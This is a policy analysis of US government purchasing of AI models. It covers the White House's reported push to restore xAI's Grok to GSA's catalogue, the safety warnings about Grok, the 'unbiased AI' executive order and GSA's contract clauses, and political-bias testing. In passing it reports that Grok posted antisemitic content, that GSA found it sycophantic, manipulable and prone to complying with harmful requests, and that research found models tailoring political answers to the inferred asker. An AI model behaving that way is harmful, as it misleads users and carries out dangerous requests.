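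In January 2021 the Pentagon warned Congress that lengthy litigation over the claim of political interference could put the JEDI contract's future in doubt. In April the judge refused to dismiss the claim, and in July the Pentagon cancelled the contract, saying that its needs had changed. No court ever decided whether Trump had influenced the award.

Even if Trump's remarks changed nobody's score, they gave Amazon a claim that could have led to years of argument over what the president had said to whom. Without them, Amazon would have had an ordinary dispute about how the Pentagon assessed two offers. A leader who wants an award to survive a legal challenge is better off saying nothing about the bidders.

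In December 2022 the Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, almost four and a half years after it first asked for offers for JEDI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won places and compete for individual orders worth up to $9 billion in total. With four winners, a leader who dislikes one company can do less damage when the main contract is awarded. But the individual orders are smaller and attract less attention, so interference in them would be harder to notice.

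### Grok's removal and return

The allegation about JEDI was that a president wanted a company kept out. With Grok, the White House reportedly wanted one let in.

GSA had been preparing to sell Grok well before that. Its staff met xAI representatives, without Elon Musk, on 4 June 2025, and a service agreement on the website of the reseller Carahsoft was marked "GSA Approved" and dated 26 June, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. In early July, Grok published posts praising Hitler and made conspiratorial comments about people with Jewish surnames. xAI took the chatbot offline for a time, PolitiFact reported. The company later apologised and blamed a change to its code. On 14 July, the day of the Pentagon award, xAI announced that it was also in GSA's catalogue, according to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025).

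By mid-August, Grok was gone from Carahsoft's federal listings, and GSA had launched its USAi platform without it. Two people told Wired they believed GSA had dropped a planned Grok deal because of the July posts. GSA told FedScoop that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion" and that it was treating all companies equally. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, had said that month that a team was evaluating Grok 3 and Grok 4 and would take the results to a safety board.

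Later in August, Josh Gruenbaum, then the head of GSA's purchasing arm, emailed his staff that "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH." Wired obtained the email, and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes it. Gruenbaum asked someone to contact Carahsoft immediately. By the end of the month, agencies could buy both versions of Grok.

Gruenbaum's emailed instruction named one company and gave neither a requirement that Grok met nor a reason for the hurry. By contrast, any vendor could try to meet the general call for unbiased models that GSA had published earlier that month.

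Outsiders know about the instruction only because Gruenbaum wrote it down. "The WH" could mean the president, his chief of staff or a junior aide. An auditor would need to know which one it was and whether that person gave a reason.

It is less clear whether the White House overrode a technical finding. Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, a summary of Wired's reporting, says Grok became available "following internal reviews". If those reviews had cleared the model before the email, the White House only sped up a decision GSA had already made. Yet Grok was still missing from USAi the following February, largely because of safety concerns, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

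Both accounts can be true. A catalogue listing means agencies may buy a product, while GSA used Whitman's tests to decide which models to offer on its own platform, USAi. The White House may therefore have got GSA to sell other agencies a model that GSA's own testers had not cleared for USAi, without breaking any testing rule.

Favouritism is only one possible motive. *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Musk called for Trump's impeachment in June and that the two men were not seen talking in public again until 21 September, weeks after the email. The White House may simply have wanted every leading American model in the catalogue. GSA added Meta's models on 22 September and signed the 42-cent Grok deal three days later. Gruenbaum said he liked "strong competition and market tension" between the companies.

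FedScoop reported that more than 30 advocacy groups objected to the deal, arguing among other things that Grok violated the administration's own order on neutral AI. GSA repeated that it was weighing all vendors equally. That is hard to believe about the catalogue listing, because someone at the White House asked for one vendor by name in the email. The email is weaker evidence that xAI gained much, because GSA had already listed Grok once and might have restored it anyway.

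### What GSA could have done with the email

GSA could have met a request for more models without singling out xAI. It could have published the conditions for a listing, such as security terms and a passing score on Whitman's tests, and restored Grok once it met them. This would have satisfied the White House if it wanted a full catalogue. If it wanted to help Musk, the delay would have annoyed it, and its reaction would have been evidence of that motive.

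An official who receives such a message can also ask who gave the instruction, when, why, and how far testing had got by then, and record the answers in the contract file. The official can ask this without disobeying, and a leader with a good reason loses almost nothing by stating it. The record also protects the official if the purchase goes wrong. After JEDI, the inspector general made a related recommendation that the Pentagon consider requiring written analysis to support the main decisions on its largest contracts of that type.

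Keeping evaluators' names secret also helps. During JEDI, the Pentagon promised to keep the names confidential, which made the evaluators hard to pressure. After the award, one of its lawyers had the names sent to both bidders, against department policy. He told investigators that he wanted to be open because of the allegations about Trump. His reasoning is understandable, but future evaluators may not believe the promise. Two officials said that anonymity also protects evaluators from harassment and damage to their careers, and those risks continue after a contract is signed.

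### The safety warnings

By February 2026 a GSA team had circulated a report on Grok to the agency's senior officials. It described "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning Grok too readily carried out harmful requests when it ran without extra safeguards. GSA also considered the model too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, according to Wilkins in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*.

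Ed Forst, GSA's administrator, took the concerns to the White House. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then called xAI, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*. The company told her that it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes. This was relevant because GSA had criticized Grok without safeguards, and a government version with better safeguards might behave well. GSA could check by running the same tests on that version.

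The White House deserves some credit, since Wiles did not ignore a warning about a product that her own colleagues had reportedly pushed. But around the same time, GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on USAi, even though the platform offered no xAI model. The logo gave xAI publicity it had not earned by passing the tests. Gruenbaum told the Wall Street Journal that GSA had "followed established procedures" in evaluating Grok and was determined to "keep it on schedule".

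In November 2024 the National Security Agency, the Pentagon agency that collects electronic intelligence and protects government systems, reviewed several language models and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Anthropic's Claude. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok, citing weak safeguards, training data that was hard to trace, and too little effort by xAI to attack its own system in search of flaws. Later Matthew Johnson, the department's head of responsible AI, had his team circulate memos questioning whether Grok met government ethics standards. He resigned in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. When the Journal asked him for comment, Johnson pointed to a farewell post praising his team.

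These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, and some officials may prefer other vendors or dislike Musk. The NSA reviewed a version of Grok that was more than a year old by then, which is a long time for an AI model. But staff at three separate bodies raised safety or security concerns, some of them before Musk had any role in government, so a shared dislike of his politics is a poor explanation for those concerns.

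### Approval for classified use

On 23 February 2026 Axios reported that the Pentagon had agreed to let xAI's models into classified systems. The approval covers secret intelligence analysis, weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Particle.news. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of AI, had sold his xAI shares the month before.

There is no public evidence that the White House ordered this. The Pentagon's general requirement that vendors allow every lawful use of their models could also explain it. xAI accepted that term and Anthropic refused it. A buyer that is about to lose the model it relies on for classified work has an ordinary reason to approve another quickly.

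The approval looks worse on the fourth question. Officials inside and outside the Pentagon had warned about Grok, and the department did not say publicly what it had done about the warnings. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it was "excited" to have xAI, which he called one of America's "national champion" AI companies, a term for firms that a government supports for the sake of the country's standing. The phrase may explain why officials wanted xAI to succeed, but it does not address whether an enemy could corrupt Grok's data.

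Warren (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the department had tested Grok as it tests other purchases, what it had required xAI to fix, and whether it had been in touch with Musk about the agreement. The test results would be the most useful answer. If the Pentagon tested Grok after the warnings and found the problems solved, it did not override anyone, and it could say so without revealing much.

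Later events do not fit a simple account of favouritism towards xAI. By May, it was one of seven companies approved for the classified networks. The Pentagon had announced in December 2025 that Grok would join GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, but *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that staff could not use it there until 31 August 2026. ChatGPT became available on the same day, although the Pentagon had announced it about seven weeks after Grok. If xAI had powerful allies in the department, they did not get it through this approval any faster than OpenAI.

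Both products are cleared to handle sensitive unclassified data. That clearance concerns the security of the systems that store and process the data, so it offers some reassurance about leaks but very little about whether Grok flatters its users or follows harmful instructions.

### How much agencies use Grok

Listing a model in the catalogue lets agencies buy it but does not mean they will. The best figures on use come from the inventory of AI uses that civilian agencies report each year, which Reuters examined in *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026). The 2025 inventory contained more than 400 uses with a named vendor, and only three of them, less than 1 per cent, involved Grok. OpenAI's technology accounted for 234, Google's for 33 and Anthropic's for 26.

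The three Grok entries were limited tests at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission, a small agency that helps states run elections. The commission said its evaluation was "ongoing". The records also show the personnel office and the health department using Grok for simple jobs such as first drafts and social media posts.

The gap with OpenAI exaggerates Grok's failure because OpenAI's total includes Microsoft Copilot, which comes with office software that many agencies already use. Grok also entered the catalogue permanently only in late August 2025, so it had about four months to appear in that year's inventory. Claude and Gemini are fairer comparisons, but agencies could get both through cloud companies before either model's own GSA deal began. Many agencies left the vendor's name blank, and they disagreed about what counts as a use. An entry can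 also represent ten people or ten thousand. Still, none of these problems seems large enough to explain the gap between 3 entries and 26.

The Agriculture Department is sponsoring xAI's application for a higher security approval, yet three of its technology staff told Reuters that they knew of nobody there using Grok. A Pentagon source said that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, generally did not use Grok, and that the more sophisticated engineering groups there used Claude or Gemini, in part because Grok was "just not the best model out there". xAI did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions about government use, and neither the Pentagon nor DARPA commented.

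The White House could get Grok into the catalogue within days, but it could not easily get thousands of officials to choose it. Program offices make that choice, and they have work to do and can compare products. In April 2026 xAI lost a bid to build a Grok-based product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because the chatbot had not met the department's requirements, according to a person familiar with the bid. If that account is right, the department applied its own criteria to a company the White House had asked for by name.

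Low use does not make the August instruction proper, and access had some value to xAI even if agencies rarely used Grok. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public that spring and could tell investors that the government had approved its AI. The inventory also leaves out the Pentagon, where xAI has its largest known government deal and where a mistake by Grok could do the most harm.

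## Writing a requirement that a model be politically neutral

Political leaders can influence what agencies buy by putting their demands into every contract instead of pressuring officials in private. President Trump did this in July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which requires agencies to buy only politically neutral language models. The order is public and applies to every vendor, so it looks much less like steering purchases than asking for Grok by name in an email does. But people disagree about what "neutral" means, and someone in the government has to decide which models qualify.

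### The two Unbiased AI Principles

The order covers large language models (LLMs), which generate text in reply to a user's prompts. Agency heads may buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" two principles.

Truth-seeking means that models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

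Under the order, ideological neutrality means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Its one example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

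Because of this exception, an official who asks for the best case against a carbon tax can get a one-sided answer. A developer can also build in a judgment if users can see it. The order tells OMB to let vendors meet this condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation). For instance, a company could instruct its model never to take a side on abortion and publish that instruction.

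It is unclear how far disclosure protects a vendor. The exception for disclosure applies only to the ban on encoding judgments, and the requirement in the previous sentence that tools be neutral has no exception. The word "intentionally" causes a similar problem, because a model can pick up a political slant from its training text without anyone planning it. The ban does not cover an accidental slant, but the broader neutrality requirement might.

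### Why the White House wanted the rule

The order calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive of these ideologies" and supports this with three examples, without naming the companies. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made images celebrating those of other races. A third told a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

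The first example matches Google's Gemini, which produced such pictures in February 2024. Google paused the feature and admitted the error. A picture of a female pope from the Middle Ages is a mistake whatever one thinks of DEI, and a government has good reason to avoid a product that makes such mistakes. Two of the three examples concern images, although the order's definition of an LLM covers only models that generate language.

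The truth-seeking principle already covers factual mistakes, so neutrality adds something mainly where the facts do not settle the answer. The order gives buyers very little help with those cases. The two principles can also conflict. The order's description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Psychologists have studied unconscious bias for decades and still disagree about how much it affects behaviour. A truthful answer about their research has to use the concept, so an official could call the answer ideological.

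All three of the order's examples also come from one side of American politics. A model that invented statistics to flatter the president would break the same rules, but the order gives officials no example of this kind. A later president could replace DEI with a dogma associated with the right and leave the rest of the order unchanged.

### The documents that vendors must supply

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from OMB's director, tells agencies how to apply the order. The memorandum, M-26-04, came out on 11 December, three weeks after the order's deadline. It repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (Axios, 2025) points out that "woke" appears only in the order's title, and that the guidance reads more like the government's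 usual treatment of high-risk contracts.

The memorandum tells agencies to collect documents at two levels, enough to judge for themselves whether a model is politically neutral. It does not define what counts as dogma or set a passing score.

| Level | When it applies | What the agency asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Every request for offers to supply an LLM | The developer's policy on acceptable use; a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores; user guides; a way for users to report outputs that break the principles |
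| Enhanced | When the agency decides that its planned use calls for more | Training steps that affect accuracy; system prompts; content filters; attempts to provoke biased output; training done abroad; changes made to satisfy other governments' rules; results and methods of bias tests; controls the agency can adjust; changes made by a reseller |

Large developers already publish most of the minimum documents. None of these documents has to include a test of political bias, so a vendor could meet the minimum without giving any evidence that its model is neutral. This keeps costs low for small companies and limits how often officials have to rule on politics. But an agency with real doubts about a model must use the enhanced list, and the memorandum leaves the choice of whether to use it almost entirely to the agency.

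Vought's most useful guidance is that agencies should match what they request to how they will use the model. He suggests that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and that agencies may need more documents for a chatbot that serves the public. He also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Resellers may be unable to supply much because they depend on the developer's cooperation.

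The memorandum applies to new requests for offers and new orders. Where practicable, agencies should also add the requirements to existing contracts, and do so before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies and give staff a way to report violations.

National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to follow the memorandum for those systems when they can. The exemption covers the Pentagon's classified networks, where a slanted intelligence summary could do far more damage than a slanted draft press release. The mandatory rules also don't cover free open-source models, but agencies should still check them before use.

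Agencies should label the requirements as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, to support termination for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The label could also matter under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages against a company that knowingly hides a material breach when it asks for payment. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label does not settle whether a breach is material, and it would be hard to prove that a company knew it had broken such a vague rule. Even so, a cautious company might make its model avoid political subjects altogether, including those that officials need to ask about.

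The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, but the order has no end date. If the memorandum lapses, agencies will still have to require neutral models, but without the memorandum's list of documents or its limits on what agencies should demand.

### Three versions of GSA's clause

GSA turned the principles into contract language that vendors would have to sign. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the current clause at the end of September. The table covers only the parts that relate to neutrality.

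| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Contractors that supply AI or use it in their work for GSA's customers | Contractors whose LLMs process government data, except in common products such as word processors or for incidental tasks | Contractors that sell the government a product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| What is forbidden | Favouring "ideological dogmas" such as DEI; intentionally encoding partisan judgments | The same, without naming DEI and with a list of methods | No express ban on partisan judgments; models must put accuracy and objectivity first and admit uncertainty |
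| Effort required | "Commercial efforts" | The contractor must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Government testing | At any time, with private benchmarks | At any time, but the government must explain the basis for a finding against the contractor | Automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
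| Contractor's liability for shutdown costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25 per cent of the affected order |

#### March: stricter than the order

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further than the president's executive order. It banned contractors from intentionally encoding ideological judgments but left out the exception for judgments that the user prompted or could see. It also made contractors pay to shut down a system after a termination for bias without first giving them time to fix the problem, although the order requires "a reasonable period to cure".

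Contractors would also have had to follow future OMB directives on AI "to the maximum extent possible" whenever the government asked, so they would have agreed to political requirements that had not yet been written. The draft let agencies and contractors renegotiate several parts of the clause for a particular order, but not the part on neutrality.

Lawyers and companies objected quickly. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that the draft gave no standard for telling "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. State laws increasingly require companies to test AI for bias against demographic groups, and the firm feared that the government could treat those tests as forbidden ideology. Other critics focused on the clause's breadth, its ban on foreign components and its licence for any lawful government use. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause.

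#### June: clearer procedure, stricter duty

Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that neutrality was the one area where the June draft was stricter. GSA removed the words "commercial efforts", which meant that a contractor had to ensure a model was neutral rather than only try to. The contractor could no longer excuse a biased model by pointing to its supplier's normal commercial practice.

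The draft also listed ways a contractor might introduce ideology. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* quotes the list, which includes "training data selection, fine-tuning" and system prompts. The list made the ban more specific about methods, but what counted as ideology remained as vague as before. The sentence Venable quotes also lacks the order's exception for prompted or visible judgments.

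GSA's clause no longer named DEI. The change followed complaints like the one from Baker Botts, but OMB had dropped the same words six months earlier, so GSA may have been copying OMB. The legal effect was probably small, since the executive order still names DEI and officials would interpret the clause with the order in mind.

The procedural changes mattered more. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that a contractor would owe shutdown costs only if it failed to correct a violation after receiving written notice. The government would have to disclose enough for the contractor to understand the finding and respond. A company that suspected a political motive could then at least have disputed the evidence.

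#### October: most of the neutrality language goes

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, argued that contractors who do not control a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", as reported by Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for them and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts. Palantir and the members of both groups would benefit from a weaker clause, but their point about control is sound, because a reseller can pass on a complaint about a slanted answer but cannot retrain the model.

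Four civil-society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), also objected to the neutrality requirements. They had no contracts to protect, so their objections are better evidence than the companies' that the wording was a problem.

GSA then cut most of it. The October clause keeps the substance of the truth-seeking requirement as a duty to make reasonable efforts, but drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from the normal purchasing regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause does not apply when contractors use LLMs only in their own internal systems.

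Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman greeted the removal of "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause with "Hallelujah". In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), she said the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". The phrase remains in one provision, which requires contractors to supply documents and testing methods related to the principles when asked, but the clause no longer lists the principles.

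The October clause is also hard to reconcile with the executive order, under which agencies must still require compliance with both principles in every LLM contract. M-26-04 extends that duty to individual orders. An agency buying from GSA's catalogue may therefore add its own neutrality term. If many agencies do, vendors will face varying terms that got much less public scrutiny than GSA's drafts.

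### How officials could use a vague standard

Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the October clause left "less opportunity for political weaponization" than the earlier drafts, but still some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor". That room comes mostly from choices that the clause and the memorandum leave to officials.

The mix of questions in a neutrality test can determine which models pass. Suppose model A gives slanted answers to 10 per cent of questions about race and 2 per cent of questions about elections, while model B has the reverse rates. An agency rejects any model that slants more than 5 per cent of its answers. If four-fifths of the test questions are about race, A scores 8.4 per cent and fails, while B scores 3.6 per cent and passes. If four-fifths are about elections, the results are reversed. An official who preferred B could choose the first test without falsifying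 anything, and a vendor that never saw the test could not object to the mix of questions.

An agency has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to answer them. That reason does not apply to the topics, their weights or the pass mark, which the agency could publish before it tests any models.

Officials also choose how many documents to request. Under M-26-04, an agency could ask a company that criticizes the government for everything on the enhanced list and ask a friendly company for only the minimum. Each request might look reasonable alone, but the critic would have weeks of extra work and more chances to make a mistake. The agency can prevent this by deciding which documents to require based on the intended use, before it knows who will bid, and then requiring the same ones from every bidder.

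The June draft tied suspension of a model to a problem that the vendor could fix. Allowing suspension "at any time" instead probably matters less than it seems, because US agencies can already end most contracts for their own convenience, and an agency that pays by use with no minimum spend can stop using the product. A quick suspension is also the right response when a model leaks files or starts praising Hitler. The greater danger is to the vendor's reputation, because a public suspension for "ideological content" could scare off other customers before anyone had shown that the finding was right. Requiring a written reason within a few days would reduce that danger without slowing the response to a real emergency.

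Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing models for bias but worries about the term "unsolicited ideological content". She said it could be code for deciding that certain content is ideological "and therefore we won't work with you". The clause is too new for anyone to know whether officials will use it that way.

Favouritism would be harder to detect than punishment. A company that loses a contract for alleged bias will usually complain, which leaves a record. If officials never test a friendly company's model, they make no adverse finding, and there may be no decision to examine.

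### The complaint against Grok

Civil-society groups say that Grok has already received this kind of lenient treatment. More than 30 of them, led by Public Citizen, argued that Grok breaks the president's own order and asked OMB to bar it from federal systems. They sent OMB their third letter in February 2026. Later that month, after news that federal officials had raised safety concerns before the Pentagon cleared Grok for classified use, Public Citizen published *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. J.B. Branch, who works on technology companies for the group, said that "political favoritism for Elon Musk cannot substitute for independent testing".

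The complaint is strongest on truth-seeking, since Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 were neither accurate nor objective. But xAI has released newer models since then. A few days of such posts are a good reason to test a model again, but they are weaker evidence of how a later version behaves.

The neutrality part is less clear, because of the order's exception for judgments that users can see. By the time of the posts, xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts, which that month included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if the model could support them well. Readers would disagree about whether that was a political judgment or a commitment to free inquiry, but xAI had disclosed it, as the order encourages. The same exception would protect a company that published an instruction to promote diversity.

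The letters did not keep Grok out of GenAI.mil or GSA's catalogue. GSA maintains that it weighs all vendors equally.

The groups also had little legal power to force an answer. The executive order gives agencies a reason to reject a model, but by its own terms it creates no right enforceable against the government, so the groups could not sue an agency for failing to apply it to a favoured model. OMB's memorandum does not apply to classified systems, which were the focus of Public Citizen's February statement.

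This does not prove favouritism, since officials might have examined Grok and found that it complied. They could show this by publishing the results of the same bias test for Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to control speech, and a neutrality requirement raises the question of whose speech it controls.

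The government has a good argument that it is only choosing a product. An agency can order a history textbook without errors or a call-centre script without campaign slogans, and it can also ask for a chatbot that does not lecture its users. When the chatbot answers the public on an agency's website, its words are arguably the government's own. The White House also accepted in the executive order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models sold to private customers work.

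Vague wording does not necessarily make a requirement unconstitutional. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required a federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. The Court accepted that such words might be too vague for a criminal law, but it allowed the government more freedom when giving out money. It also warned that the case would be different if officials used subjective criteria to penalise views they disliked.

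*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) is the main authority for the other side. Congress had offered money for fighting HIV and AIDS abroad on condition that recipients adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Some groups feared this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The Court struck down the condition, six to two. It held that the government may decide what its programme pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the government could reasonably prefer partners who shared its aims.

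Under this distinction, the government may set conditions on the copy of a model that an agency uses. It is harder to say whether it may set conditions on how the company develops its models in general. Developers often train one model and sell it to everyone, so a rule about training data for government models may also change what the public gets. The executive order covers how LLMs are "developed", and even the October clause calls for reasonable efforts in training as well as configuration.

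A company could respond to a demand for neutral training by offering the government a version of its model with its own system prompt and filters. This would be fairly cheap, and a court might see it as proof that the company stayed free to say what it liked elsewhere. Training a separate model from scratch for government customers would cost far more. If an agency insisted on that, the company could argue more strongly that the contract in practice controlled its other products.

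The company would also have to show that the model's output, or the company's choices in shaping it, count as protected speech. A company's public criticism of the government is clearly speech, but courts have not settled whether a model's output or those choices are. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

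The First Amendment gives government contractors some protection from retaliation when they criticise officials. The Supreme Court ruled this way in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), in which a Kansas rubbish haulier said that the county had ended his contract because he had publicly criticised its commissioners. The government can still win such a case if it shows that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its needs as a buyer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. The Court did not decide whether bidders without an existing contract have the same protection.

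*Umbehr* is therefore more useful to a company that loses a contract after a quarrel than to one that never gets a contract. The company must also prove the government's motive, and a vague neutrality rule makes that motive easier to hide. An official angry about a chief executive's speech could justify ending the contract by citing a few slanted answers, which a determined tester can probably find in any model.

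Contractors may be cautious even where the law protects them. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that companies may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, after an appeals court backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. The case concerned a supply-chain law, not the neutrality order, but a vendor deciding whether to speak out is likely to worry about both.

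### A narrower requirement

An agency can avoid many of these problems by describing the behaviour it needs from the product. McSherry asked for requirements that contractors and "the relatively educated public" can understand. A description of a particular job can meet that standard, unlike the word "neutral".

A benefits office, for example, could require its chatbot to explain who qualifies for a payment without volunteering an opinion on whether the payment should exist. If a user asks about the policy debate, the chatbot should describe the main positions in terms their supporters would accept. The office could apply this rule only to the version it uses, not to the vendor's public products. Officials would still disagree about some answers, but a vendor would know what to build, and a losing bidder could check whether the winner had met the rule.

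This approach is harder to apply to a general assistant that millions of staff use for everything from spreadsheets to speeches. No list of tasks could cover all of that work, so GSA needs a broader standard for the models it offers across the government. It could still publish worked examples from both sides of politics. For example, an order could list distorted answers about immigrants' crime rates and about police shootings as equal failures, which would give vendors more guidance than the word "dogma" does.

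## Testing whether a model is politically neutral

An agency that requires a neutral model needs a way to tell which models qualify. Researchers usually look for political slant, a tendency to treat one side's people, positions or requests better than the other's, but they have no standard way to measure it. Andrew Hall of Stanford, who helped run one of the largest studies, wrote in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's push for unbiased AI did not yet include a definition of bias or a way to measure it. The main methods measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

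### Why no model can be fully neutral

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that every way of handling a political question has some political content. A middle-of-the-road answer still takes a moderate position. Refusing to answer tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some political movements reject. Training adds technical obstacles, because models learn from slanted text and from human raters with their own opinions.

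Neutrality is also hard to check, whether evaluators judge it by the developer's intentions, which they cannot see, or by the model's effect on users, which they cannot predict well. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the philosopher John Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible because institutions such as schools always bias the social climate.

This argument rules out perfect neutrality, but an agency can manage with partial neutrality. Fisher and colleagues agree. They treat neutrality as a matter of degree and describe eight ways to approximate it.

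| Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no answer | The choice of facts can hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Answers get long, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels it | The answer can still persuade |
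| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and topics alike | It cannot adapt to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's views | It reinforces what the user already thinks |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known slant | The slant remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different slants | Users have to compare conflicting answers |

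Some definitions of neutrality are incompatible. A model cannot treat all users alike and also mirror each user's politics, so an agency that asks only for "neutrality" has not told vendors what to build. For most office work, uniform neutrality and reasonable pluralism seem to fit best, because officials of any party should get the same help and see the main arguments.

### When balance conflicts with accuracy

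Some politically charged questions have factual answers. For example, Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election, so a model that gave equal space to the claim that he lost would be balanced but wrong. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism". They also warn that if one side's sources are less reliable on a subject, a model may have to include worse information to look balanced.

The conflict can also arise in training. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which training models to be truthful also moved them to the left. The accurate answers in that research may have matched the left's view more often, or the researchers may have happened to choose facts that the left gets right. Until someone establishes which explanation is right, a buyer should not assume that a more truthful model will also score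 as more neutral.

An agency can score a model for accuracy on questions with established answers and separately for balance on the rest. Many questions mix facts and values and need to be split first. For example, whether to restrict immigration depends partly on values, but whether immigration lowers wages is a factual question on which economists disagree, so a good answer explains the disagreement. Reviewers from both parties could sort the questions, but they should rely on certified election results, official statistics and court findings, so that neither party can have a fact treated as an opinion just by disputing it.

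### Fixed questionnaires

The oldest method is to give a model a political quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and the answers determine a position on an economic scale and a social scale. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and they usually place leading models on the left.

A model's result on a political test depends heavily on how the tester asks the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) ran the Political Compass Test in 300 configurations on eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all strongly affected their scores.

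Models also change their answers depending on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six frontier models. They used 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and compared the models' answers with those of real voters. With no information about the asker, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent.

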